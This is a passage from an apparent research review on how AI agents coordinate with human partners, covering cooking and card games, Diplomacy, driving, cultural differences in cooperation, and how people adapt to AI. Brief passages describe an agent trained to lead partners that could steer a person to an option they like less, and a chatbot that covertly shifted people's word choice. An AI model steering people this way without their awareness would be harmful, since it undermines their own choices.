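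People in Liang and colleagues' trial also praised partners that adapted to them and behaved predictably. One participant began leaving onions on the counter to save time and noticed that the agent then did the same. Here too, ratings and scores ranked agents differently. In the new kitchen, people rated the agent trained on a generative model of human games above the one trained with a plain clone, although its average score was about eight points lower.

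In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues asked three experts to judge 28 tournament games each, seven from every agent, without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a Diplodocus agent both as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two preferred Diplodocus-Low as a partner, but the third called it very weak. One of those two least wanted to work with Diplodocus-High, the tournament winner, which seemed "very much in it for itself". The same expert would have loved to have DORA in a game because its mistakes would make winning easier. Allies in Diplomacy are also rivals, so a popular partner may be one that is easy to exploit.

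### Driving

Both approaches have produced strong results in simulated driving. Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied human-regularised training to traffic in *Human-Compatible Driving Partners through Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using a clone trained on 30 minutes of human driving. Cars that only imitate people tend to collide often once they have to react to each other. The regularised agents reached their goals 93 per cent of the time, with a collision rate of 3 per cent. They also scored better on proxy measures of coordination with human drivers, especially in scenes where cars had to negotiate.

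A year later, in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving agent on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any recordings of people. The agent beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including tests that placed it among recorded human drivers. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the two methods, because the teams used different simulators and scenes, and the second team trained on a far larger scale. But the second result is a serious problem for the view that a driving agent must learn from human driving.

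Driving may suit the general approach unusually well. Road markings and traffic law already settle many of the conventions that Hanabi players have to work out, and a designer can build those conventions into the simulator's maps and rewards. An agent trained this way gets a good deal of information about how people have agreed to drive, even without recordings of them. Recorded traffic is also a limited test of cooperation. In the simplest version, a recorded car follows its original path whatever the agent does, so the test cannot show whether a driver would have given way.

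### Agents written by language models

In late November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported results that make the two approaches harder to tell apart. They had language models write cooperative agents as ordinary computer programs. Each model worked for up to two hours with standard coding tools and a description of the game. It could run test games but could not read the simulator's code, search the internet or see what other runs had produced. The researchers told each model to write an agent that would score well with partners written independently. While working, the model saw scores only from self-play, and the finished program played without further help from the model.

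They made six programs with each model, wording the instructions differently each time, then paired the programs with each other. One test was Overcooked V2, a harder version of the cooking game in which players see only part of the kitchen and the recipe changes. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In some kitchens, a player has to infer the recipe from what a partner puts in the pot. In others, a player can give up 5 points to reveal the recipe, or the pair has to agree on a signal during the game and correct it when a delivery fails.

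These are the inter-seed cross-play scores, with the highest score from any earlier method in the third column:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the recipe, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Infer the recipe, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Pay to reveal, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Pay to reveal, ring | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
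| Settle on a signal, simple | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Settle on a signal, wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The self-play agents scored between 145 and 195 when paired with themselves, so they had learned to cook but used incompatible signals. Several pool-based methods failed for a different reason. The generative method from Liang and colleagues, for example, averaged no more than 24 points in any kitchen even in self-play, which suggests that it never properly learned this version of the game.

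The programs did equally well in Yokai, where players look at face-down cards and move them to group them by colour. In the standard nine-card game with perfect memory, the best earlier inter-seed score was 4.8, and programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3. With imperfect memory, earlier methods scored almost nothing and the best programs averaged 6.9. In a separate study, pairs of people averaged 5.7 in this version, though over only 25 games. With sixteen cards, the earlier method Chirra and colleagues list scored zero, and programs written by both leading models averaged 8.0.

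In every version of Overcooked V2 and Yokai that Chirra and colleagues tested, pairs of programs from different companies' models also beat the best earlier inter-seed score. The highest scores came from pairing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Some mixed pairs still scored noticeably lower than a program playing with itself.

Results depended heavily on the model's ability. In an earlier study, programs written by older models, including GPT-5.2, coordinated badly even in simple games. The weaker models that Chirra and colleagues tested also did much worse than the leading ones. GPT-6 Astra beat the best conventional learning method in nine of ten environments even when it had to write its program in one attempt, without testing it. Testing and revision usually improved the result. Claude Fable 5.1 recorded in its working notes that it wrote alternative partners to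 test its program with, much as a designer using fictitious co-play builds a pool of partners.

Hanabi allowed a closer comparison with human play. Chirra and colleagues used the human proxies from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge and the bot that follows the Hanabi community's beginner conventions. The hybrid in the table is the neural network they trained to match a program written from those conventions.

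| Agent | Inter-seed cross-play | With the human proxies | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, given the conventions | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
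| Hybrid, using GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The method in the table's first row rewards an agent for keeping its choices somewhat random, which stops separate runs from settling on different conventions. It has the highest inter-seed score but the lowest scores with both kinds of human-like partner. The hybrid in the last row uses the same learning method and adds only the term for matching the program. Its inter-seed score is almost the same, but it scores about 10 points higher with the proxies and more than 17 points higher with the bot, so the inter-seed score gave almost no indication of compatibility with human conventions.

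Supplying the conventions as text also made the programs' own scores with the bot much higher. Claude Fable 5.1's average rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. The text also enabled programs to complete finesses, a skill that off-belief learning lacks. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs never completed a finesse without the conventions, but with the conventions they completed 32 per cent of the available ones, compared with 48 per cent for a team of bots.

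With the proxies, however, the text made little difference, raising some models' scores slightly and lowering others'. The recorded games used to build the proxies may include habits that the text leaves out. The weaker models' programs scored lower in self-play with the conventions than without them. GPT-5.5's average fell from 16.76 to 11.40, and the average for GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest model, fell from 13.82 to 1.54.

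It is hard to say which side these results support, because the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Two programs may both treat a partner's onion as a sign that the recipe needs onions because people would read it that way. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that such shared knowledge may help, and they checked whether the models had memorised the tests. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, and the leading models' programs also worked together in two newly designed kitchens. In Hanabi, the models could recall most of the beginner conventions before receiving the text, so they had this knowledge even when they wrote programs without it.

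These checks make memorised solutions an unlikely explanation. They cannot rule out a more general human influence, since GPT-6 Astra could fail to name a kitchen and still know how people cook together. But shared knowledge is not enough by itself, because the instruction to work with strangers also made a difference. When Chirra and colleagues instead told the same models to maximise their self-play score, the programs became less compatible across runs, and the gap was larger for more capable models.

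The results in Overcooked V2 and Yokai reasonably count in favour of coordination with any partner, since no one recorded human play or specified a population of partners in either. The Hanabi results favour human compatibility, since the largest gains came from telling the model which conventions its partners would follow.

None of these tests involved people, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings. An experiment like Siu and colleagues' that paired people with the hybrid and with off-belief learning would show whether the hybrid's two-point lead with the proxies holds with people, and whether they notice it.

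## Is there one human population?

The people who tested these agents included members of a board game club, paid online participants and Diplomacy players of every level. These groups may have different habits, so an agent fitted to one may fail with another. This is a serious objection to human compatibility as a target, because the problem is well posed only once the designer has named a specific human population.

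People follow different conventions, as British and French drivers do. They also vary in skill, so a move that an expert understands may confuse a beginner. And some people are less willing than others to cooperate with a machine, even one that cooperates with them. An agent can often learn a partner's convention by watching, but it can't turn a beginner into an expert.

### Two conventions in one population

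Suppose 70 per cent of people always pick A in the matching game and 30 per cent always pick B. If the agent plays a single round with each person, its best response is A. It averages 0.7, scoring 1 with the majority and 0 with everyone else.

Over ten rounds, the agent can open with A and then copy its partner's last pick. It scores 10 with the majority and 9 with the minority, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7. An agent that always picks A averages 7 because it never scores with the minority.

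Copying doesn't help in a one-off meeting, such as two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road. It also works poorly if the first mistake does a lot of damage. If a mismatch in the first round subtracts 20 points, the copying agent's average falls to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (9 − 20) = 3.7, and it scores −11 with each member of the minority.

The partner may also be trying to adapt. If the partner opens with B and then copies too, the players swap picks every round and never match. An agent that kept picking A would score 9 with this partner but 0 with one who always picks B. A compromise is to keep the same pick after a match and toss a coin after a mismatch to decide whether to switch. This scores about 8 with a partner who opens with B, whether that partner then keeps picking B, copies, or also tosses a coin.

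### Differences between and within countries

Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, ran online experiments with more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. According to the press release *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), two players each chose one of three ways to divide some money: 30 cents each, 20 for one and 50 for the other, or the reverse. They got nothing unless they chose the same division.

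Most players chose the equal division, but players in India chose an unequal one more often than Americans did. Indian players could usually predict when other Indians would do this, but they wrongly expected it of Americans too. Americans wrongly expected Indians to choose the equal division. Pairs from the same population matched more often and earned more than mixed pairs, so even people had trouble coordinating with partners from an unfamiliar population.

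But a difference in habits does not always require a different agent. The unequal divisions pay 70 cents in total and the equal one pays 60. If an agent is designed to maximize the total, the equal division is its best choice in any population where more than about 54 per cent of people choose it, because 60 × 0.54 is slightly more than 70 × 0.46. Two populations can differ significantly and both be above that threshold.

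The choice of game can also affect how large a cultural difference appears. *Collectivism-individualism* compared Israeli and Chinese players in coordination games without communication and found differences in both strategy and success. It cautions that the design of the games may explain part of the gap in success.

National averages can hide differences between neighbours. Brooks, Hoff and Pandey (2018), in *Cultural impediments to learning to cooperate*, recruited high-caste and low-caste men from the same ten villages in northern India. There were 122 participants, according to Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor*. Each man played five rounds of a stag hunt with one anonymous partner, then five with another, and only one of the two partners shared his caste status. If both men cooperated, each gained 4 rupees. A man who cooperated alone lost 3, and a man who played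 safe gained 1 whatever his partner did.

By the last round with a given partner, 73 per cent of low-caste pairs were cooperating, compared with 32 per cent of high-caste pairs and 50 per cent of mixed pairs. The largest difference in behaviour came after a man had cooperated and his partner had not. In the next round, 71 per cent of low-caste men cooperated again, compared with 42 per cent of high-caste men.

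Differences in wealth and education did not explain the gap. Brooks and colleagues think many high-caste men saw the loss as a slight and retaliated. A separate survey supports this explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove it.

A first mistake can reduce what an agent earns in later rounds. Suppose that the men would treat an agent as they treated each other, and that the agent plays safe in the first round while its partner cooperates. If the agent then switches to cooperation, it can expect 0.71 × 4 − 0.29 × 3 = 1.97 rupees in the next round with a low-caste partner. With a high-caste partner, it can expect 0.42 × 4 − 0.58 × 3 = −0.06 rupees, so it would do better to play safe again for 1 rupee. The copying agent's average of 9.7 applies when every partner overlooks its first mistake.

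### Willingness to cooperate with a machine

Recordings of people playing with each other cannot show how they would treat a machine. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, measured how 600 people in Japan treated AI agents and human partners, and compared them with 604 people from an earlier US study. Each participant played one round of one game with either a person or an AI agent. The researchers told participants which, and set the AI to cooperate as often as people had.

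In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, giving both players 30 points, or trust the second player to choose the outcome. The second player can then cooperate, which gives both players 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. These are the shares of second players who cooperated once the first player had trusted them:

| Country | With a person | With an AI agent |
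|---|---|---|
| Japan | 66% | 56% |
| United States | 75% | 34% |

The two countries did not differ significantly in how people treated each other, but they did in how people treated the AI. Americans were more willing to take advantage of the AI, even though 83 per cent of second players predicted that it would cooperate. Those who did rated their guilt at an average of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

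The difference is large enough to change what an agent should do. An agent that moves first and cares only about its own points should trust its partner if more than 3/7 of people (about 43 per cent) cooperate. At the measured rates, trusting would earn an average of 39 points in Japan but only 24 in the United States, where the agent would do better to take the safe 30. If a designer pooled the two countries equally, the rate would be 45 per cent and the agent would trust everyone, including Americans. A designer who had only recordings of Americans playing each other would expect 75 per cent to cooperate and make the same mistake. If the agent valued both players' points equally, it should always trust, since the total would be at least 100 points instead of 60.

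The evidence from the other game was weaker. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players choose at once, 36 per cent of Americans cooperated with the AI and 49 per cent with a person. In Japan the two rates were almost equal, but Karpus and colleagues could not establish that the gap differed between the countries. They also had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed in Japan, so people there may exploit machines a little too. The AI's points benefited nobody, so people might cooperate more with a machine that is serving someone, such as a robot taxi carrying a passenger.

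Cooperation between people may vary less than these games suggest. Karpus and colleagues cite a survey of 1,506 studies that found little variation across 70 societies, although individual experiments do find differences. *Cooperation, decision time, and culture* describes an online game in which players repeatedly chose whether to contribute to a shared benefit. In the first round, most of the 1,059 American participants cooperated, while most of the 337 Indians did not. But a large majority of each group refused to cooperate when their neighbours in the game had been uncooperative.

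### Skill

Much of the evidence on skill comes from simulated partners. The level-5 Hanabi agent has trouble with literal hints, and fictitious co-play works better when it includes half-trained partners. Both results suggest that an agent trained only with strong players will play poorly with weaker ones, but neither measures how such an agent would do with human beginners.

The Diplomacy tournament included novices and experts, but each agent's average score combined its games with all of them. A trial could measure the effect of the human players' skill directly by pairing the same agents with novices and experts and reporting the agents' scores separately for each group. The novices would need to get little practice, or they would stop being novices during the trial.

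### Who ends up in the data

Earlier stag hunt experiments, all with American university students, found that pairs who play repeatedly almost always learn to cooperate. Brooks and colleagues found that this did not hold for high-caste men in the villages they studied. An agent designed around the students' behaviour would have predicted far too much cooperation among these men.

Even careful experiments leave some people out. Of the 1,163 people who entered Karpus and colleagues' Japanese experiment, 217 failed the comprehension tests, and another 346 gave up or never got a partner. The tests rightly keep out bots and people who aren't paying attention, but they may also exclude people who find the rules hard to follow, and an agent in public use will encounter those people too.

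Recorded games have a different bias, because they give more weight to people who play often. If ten regulars play 100 games each and 100 occasional players play one each, the regulars are 9 per cent of the people but supply 91 per cent of the data. The Hanabi proxies come from an even narrower source, a single website's community, and may represent a family playing at home poorly even if they represent that community very well.

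More data from the same source does not correct a biased sample. Suppose that 70 per cent of a club picks A but only 40 per cent of the public does. A designer who samples the club will choose A, expect a score of 0.7 and get 0.4 with the public. Recording ten times as many members would only make the estimate for the club more precise. The designer needs to sample each group separately, then weight the groups to match the people the agent will meet.

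### Learning a partner's convention during play

An agent can adapt faster if it keeps what it knows about the task apart from what it knows about each partner. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built a neural network with one task module, shared across all partners, and a separate module for each partner. Each module assigns a probability to every action. The agent's own probability of taking action a in situation s with partner i is proportional to

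g(a | s) × gᵢ(a | z),

where g is the task module, gᵢ is the partner's module and z is the task module's summary of the situation. Training also pushes g towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its practice partners.

Suppose there are four levers, two of which give a reward if both players pull the same one. If the practice partners are evenly divided between those two, the task module learns the probabilities ½, ½, 0 and 0. With a new partner, the agent starts with a fresh partner module with no clear preference, so it follows the task module and tries only the two useful levers. It then has to learn only which one this partner pulls. If just one lever gives a reward, the task module picks it without help from the partner module.

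The method relies on people keeping their conventions, which Shih and colleagues tested with 23 pairs of people. The partners sat in separate rooms and had five tries at matching their choices in each of three situations, two of which had two equally good options. They then faced three new situations. On the first try, they matched much more often where the two good options were the same as before than where the good options had changed, evidently because they carried over the convention they had just formed.

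Because of this regularity, the no-free-lunch result does not apply even though people vary. That result requires every possible rule to be equally likely, and in a mixture of human populations they are not. If half of people always pick A and half always pick B, all strategies do equally well in the first round, but over ten rounds an agent that copies its partner's last choice averages 9.5 matches, while one that never changes its choice averages 5.

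An agent can also cope with many conventions. Ten independent choices between two options allow 1,024 kinds of partner, but an agent can identify any of them from ten observations, one for each choice. Shih and colleagues' model assumes this independence. Real conventions often go together, as driving on the left and circling roundabouts clockwise do, and then fewer observations are enough. The no-free-lunch result would apply only if neither a person's group nor their past behaviour helped to predict what they would do next.

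The agent does not need to have met an exact copy of its partner, either. Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for new partners who resemble training partners. In every situation, add up the differences between the two partners' action probabilities, and suppose that the total is always less than ε. Then an agent's total scores with the two partners differ by less than

ε × T² × R / 2,

where T is the number of rounds and R is the largest reward in a round. For ten rounds worth up to 1 point each and ε = 0.1, the limit is 5 points out of 10. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the partners are very similar, though actual differences in score may be much smaller.

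Partners who adapt are harder to handle. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) pair all the agents in a self-play pool with each other, group those with similar cross-play scores, and treat each group as one convention. They then train adaptive partners that can each follow some but not all of the conventions. The final agent trains with both the fixed and the adaptive partners. It learns to test whether a partner can switch to a better convention, and to adopt the partner's convention if it can't.

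In a repeated matching game, fictitious co-play's normalised score was 95 with fixed partners but 66 with adaptive ones, even though all the conventions were equally good. ConventionPlay scored about 94 with fixed partners and 86 with adaptive ones. In a simulated factory task, pairs using other methods could get stuck, each waiting for the other to commit. When some conventions gave higher rewards than others, Sriraman and colleagues report that ConventionPlay gained 10 to 50 per cent with adaptive partners and lost up to 5 per cent with fixed ones. The loss comes from testing partners who will never switch.

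The adaptive partners also suggest that skill could be represented as the set of conventions a partner can follow. Sriraman and colleagues compare these partners to cooks who can all chop vegetables but can't all use a specialised tool. However, every partner in their tests was a program. A person might dislike being tested for several rounds, especially if they take a failed attempt at cooperation as a slight.

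### Whose score should count?

The choice between groups matters less when the agent can adapt during play. Over ten rounds, the copying agent served the minority almost as well as the majority. If the agent cannot adapt in time, someone has to decide how to trade one group's score against another's.

Suppose that 70 per cent of partners are experts and 30 per cent are novices. An ambitious play earns 10 points with an expert and nothing with a novice, and a simple play earns 6 with either. The agent has to choose before it knows which kind of partner it has. These are its expected scores under three possible aims, with a last row for an agent that can tell the groups apart:

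| Aim | With experts | With novices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average: always ambitious | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Best score for the worst-served group: always simple | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Smallest worst regret: ambitious 40% of the time | 7.6 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Separate policy for each group | 10 | 6 | 8.8 |

Regret is the gap between the agent's score with a partner and the best possible score with that partner. In the third row, it is 2.4 points for both groups. Villin and colleagues point out that maximizing the worst-case score can fail if some partners make success impossible, because training may concentrate on those partners and teach the agent nothing. Such partners cause no regret, since no agent could do better with them.

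Protecting the worst-served group can greatly reduce overall coordination when there are many conventions. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that in a one-off matching game with n options, it means picking at random, which guarantees an expected payoff of only 1/n. With 20 conventions, everyone would get an expected payoff of 0.05, even if 90 per cent of people shared one of them.

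Villin and colleagues found this kind of trade-off in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma with nine simple partners. The agent trained for the best average scored 8.54 on average and 2.00 with its worst partner, while the agent trained for the worst case scored 7.69 and 3.00. The worst-case agent had practised mainly with a partner that never cooperated, so it had not learned how to respond to one that did.

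In the cooking task, the agent trained for the worst case averaged 196 points with new simulated partners, compared with 151 for the agent trained for the best average. Its lowest score was also higher, at 66 compared with 34. But it also had the higher average with the training partners, which the other agent was meant to maximise. The other agent had therefore not found the best strategy for its own aim, so this result does not show that the worst-served group can be protected without lowering the average.

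A separate policy for each group looks best in the table because the agent in that example always identifies the group correctly. Labels such as nationality are less reliable. Suppose 60 per cent of people in one country follow B and the rest follow A. A policy that always picks B in that country scores 0 in a one-off meeting with anyone in the other 40 per cent, though a neighbouring country's policy may suit them well. If the players meet repeatedly, the agent can use the label to choose its first move and then base later moves on what its partner does.

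The designer also has to choose how much weight each group gets. Weighting people equally favours the majority. In part of their work, Sriraman and colleagues gave every convention equal weight, assuming that a new partner is equally likely to follow any of them. This raised scores by up to 40 per cent in a test where partners were spread evenly across conventions. But in a one-off meeting with a partner from the 70/30 population, equal weights would make A and B look equally good, and an agent that settled on B would average 0.3 instead of 0.7.

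The definition of a best response does not determine which weights to use. A company might weight customers by what they spend, while a regulator might require a minimum score for every group, and the two would get different agents from the same data. People can judge that choice only if the designer publishes each group's score, because an average of 0.7 could mean a score of 0.7 for everyone, or 1 for 70 per cent of people and 0 for the rest.

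## What happens when people adapt to the AI?

So far, the designer has fixed a partner distribution and looked for the agent that does best with it. But people adapt to the agent they get. A person may change tactics during a game in response to the agent, which leaves the partner distribution unchanged. Over months of dealing with the agent, people may also change the habits they bring to each new game, and the partner distribution can then depend on which agent the designer deploys.

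### Partners who react during a game

A person who copies the agent's last pick, or who stops cooperating after one disappointment, still follows a fixed rule that gives an action for every history of play. The partner distribution can include such rules, so every agent has a definite average score. Doing well with every reactive partner is much harder.

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, illustrate this with a game that two players repeat indefinitely. These are the agent's points in each round:

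| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent picks B** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agent has one of two possible partners. One picks A for as long as the agent does, but plays safe forever if the agent ever picks B. The other follows the same rule with A and B swapped. Game theorists call such strategies grim triggers. An agent that knew which partner it had could earn 2 points a round. But both players pick at the same time, so the agent has to make its first pick without knowing, and either A or B would make one of the two partners play safe forever. By tossing a coin at the start and sticking to the result, the agent can guarantee an expected average of 1.5 points a round whichever partner it has, and no strategy can guarantee more.

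An agent that knows the distribution of its partners can work out which risk to take. If 80 per cent of partners start with A, always picking A averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 points, and no strategy does better.

Few people hold a grudge forever, so Loftin and Oliehoek also consider forgiving partners. If an agent commits to one action with a forgiving partner, its long-run average reward doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Even so, they prove that for any learning algorithm, there is a forgiving partner with whom it does worse in the long run than the best single action would have. In a matching game with ten actions, the loss can be about 0.32 points a round out of a possible 1, and with more actions it can get close to 0.5.

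The proof designs the partner around the agent's algorithm. If the agent eventually settles on one action, the partner picks at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. After that, it rewards only the action the agent was least likely to settle on. If the agent never stops experimenting, the partner predicts how long each experiment will last and starts to cooperate only after that time has passed. Either way, the agent probably sees only random picks and misses an action that would have worked.

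Ordinary learning can cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose the partner in the game above responds to whichever action the agent has picked more often so far. If the agent has picked A 100 times, the partner will not switch to B until the agent has picked B more than 100 times. An agent that tries B for 50 rounds will earn nothing and may conclude that B is worthless, although B would eventually earn 2 points a round. A trial of any fixed length will be too short if the agent has already picked A enough times.

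The theorem is strong evidence against aiming to cooperate with every possible partner, or even every forgiving one. It is much weaker evidence against aiming to cooperate with people, because the troublesome partner needs complete knowledge of the agent's algorithm and, for some algorithms, may need calculations that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether an algorithm could learn to cooperate with every forgiving partner that a computer could simulate.

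### Assuming that partners adapt sensibly

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners have a reason to adapt. For instance, a partner might use a complicated strategy only if it expects to earn more than with a simple one. A partner who is certain that the agent will always pick A has no reason to use a grim trigger, because always picking A earns just as much. Another option is to limit how far partners reason about each other. A level-0 partner does not adapt, a level-1 partner adapts to level-0 partners, and a level-2 partner anticipates that adaptation.

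A follow-up by Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, makes assumptions about a whole population. Its members may want different things, and each knows only their own payoffs. Loftin and colleagues call the population socially intelligent if it meets two conditions:

- Whatever the partner does, each member earns nearly as much as the best single action would have earned against the partner's moves.
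- Any two members do nearly as well together as in some efficient equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

These conditions alone don't let a stranger cooperate with the population. Its members might begin every game with a handshake, a sequence of moves from which each player learns what the other wants. A stranger would have to guess the sequence, and a wrong guess could lead the partner to stop cooperating and protect itself.

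The agent can solve this by learning from recordings of members playing each other. It imitates a member during the opening rounds, then commits to a strategy that makes continued cooperation the partner's best option. This takes much less data than imitating people for the whole game, because the amount of data needed to guarantee good imitation grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible histories. If two players have two actions each, there are 1,024 possible histories of five rounds, but about 10³⁰ of 50 rounds.

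This supports human compatibility as a target, because the missing information is about a specific population and recordings of that population contain it. But the first condition must also hold when members of the population play with the agent. It may not hold for people who retaliate after a slight even when it leaves them worse off, as many of the high-caste men in the Indian stag hunt seemed to do.

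Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) turned the idea of levels into a training method in *NestRL*. In their version of Overcooked, two cooks must agree on one of three salads without talking, and each supplies one ingredient. Biswas and colleagues first trained a set of adaptive partners to work with simple fixed ones, then froze the adaptive partners and trained the final agent with them.

Agents trained by existing methods succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with fixed partners but only 35 to 56 per cent with new adaptive ones. The new agent succeeded 82 per cent of the time with adaptive partners. Most of the improvement came from the training partners, since the older designs reached 68 to 92 per cent when Biswas and colleagues trained them in the same way.

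The adaptive partners had learned to wait to see which salad the other cook was making. The final agent learned to choose first, and simulated partners adopted its choice in 84 per cent of the episodes it led. In a trial with 25 people, teams delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of episodes with this agent and 52.0 per cent with the best of the older ones. Participants also rated it as more adaptive, although its success with simulated partners came largely from getting them to adapt. Leading does no harm if all three salads are equally good, but such an agent could also lead its partner to an option the partner likes less.

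### When habits change between games

Suppose that matching on A pays 1 point and matching on B pays 0.8, and that 70 per cent of people currently play B. In a single round, B is the best response, averaging 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 compared with 0.30 for A. Now suppose that people get used to the agent until 90 per cent of them play whatever it plays and the rest play the other action. These are the average scores of each action with each population:

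| Population | A scores | B scores |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| After people get used to an agent that plays A | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| After people get used to an agent that plays B | 0.10 | 0.72 |

A designer who samples people before deployment will choose B. A later sample will seem to confirm the choice, because B then scores 0.72 and A would score only 0.10. Retraining on fresh data, however often, would not reveal that an agent playing A could have scored 0.90.

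*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys research on this kind of feedback, a field that Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. A forecast of light traffic can make itself wrong by drawing more drivers to the road.

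The field's two main definitions also apply to cooperative agents. Write H(π) for the partner distribution that results from deploying strategy π, and J(π, H) for the average score of π with partners from H. Then

- π is stable if no other strategy σ makes J(σ, H(π)) higher than J(π, H(π));
- π is optimal if no other strategy σ makes J(σ, H(σ)) higher than J(π, H(π)).

A stable strategy is the best response to the population that results from deploying it. An optimal strategy scores highest when each strategy is evaluated with people who have adapted to it. In the example, A and B are both stable, but only A is optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable choices to echo chambers because the data generated by a stable choice never contradict it.

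The problem is still well posed in that every strategy has a single score, J(π, H(π)). But the designer can no longer estimate that score from recordings made before deployment, and also needs to know how strongly people will adapt. Suppose a share f of people copy the agent while everyone else stays divided, with 70 per cent playing B. An agent that plays A then scores f + 0.3(1 − f), and one that plays B scores 0.8 × [f + 0.7(1 − f)]. Playing A is better only if f is above about 57 per cent.

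If f is below about 21 per cent, A isn't stable, and retraining brings the agent to B from either starting point. This resembles a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain. Under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the population responds weakly enough to changes in the model. The theorem does not guarantee that the stable model is optimal.

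Changing a convention also lowers scores while people are still learning the new one. In the original example, the agent that plays A scores 0.26 points less per game than the agent that plays B until people adapt, and 0.18 points more afterwards. If everyone adapts at the same moment, the agent that plays A has the higher total score only if the period after adaptation is at least 1.44 times as long as the period before it.

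A trial could measure f, but it would be more informative if it used whole groups. If only a few people try an agent that plays A while everyone else they meet still plays B, they have a reason to keep playing B. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) used groups to study how people settle on shared descriptions. Its 127 participants worked in groups where the proportion of AI agents ranged from zero to 75 per cent. In some versions the agents readily adopted other members' descriptions, and in others they held on to their own. Comparing these versions could help a designer compare agents that follow with agents that lead.

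### How much do people adapt?

Word choice is also a convention, since either "mug" or "cup" will do if both speakers understand it. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, updated 2026) describes an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly favoured one of two synonyms. When people then described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61 per cent of the time and the alternative 17 per cent. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 3 per cent of participants had noticed the chatbot's choice of words.

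Yakura and colleagues chose the chatbot's words at random, so the 44-percentage-point difference in the first stage measures how much the chatbot changed people's choices. It corresponds to f = 0.44 in the example above, where A would be stable but B would still be the better choice. The comparison is rough because the two words were about equally useful and people had only a short time to adapt.

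The same study also looked for changes in everyday speech in 824,634 podcast episodes with unscripted conversation. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve", a word that early versions of ChatGPT used unusually often, was about 44 per cent above its expected level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The study estimated the expected level from words with a similar history that ChatGPT did not favour. "Delve" later fell to 15 per cent below that level, after people began to recognise it as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. An earlier study of unscripted speech, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), found moderate increases in words that AI favours, but cautioned that language models may have amplified existing trends.

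People can therefore move away from an AI's convention as well as towards it. A model of adaptation in which a fixed share of people copy the agent leaves this out, because people may stop copying an agent that becomes too recognisable.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after the program AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016. Players also began to try new moves earlier in their games. The improvement remained when Shin and colleagues left out the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched the program's choice, so players had learned more than which moves to copy.

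*Computers and chess masters*, a study of how AI has changed elite chess, summarises earlier research on Go which suggests that players improved because they had access to AI programs. Korean players doing military service, who had no access, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human Go players choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo's successor.

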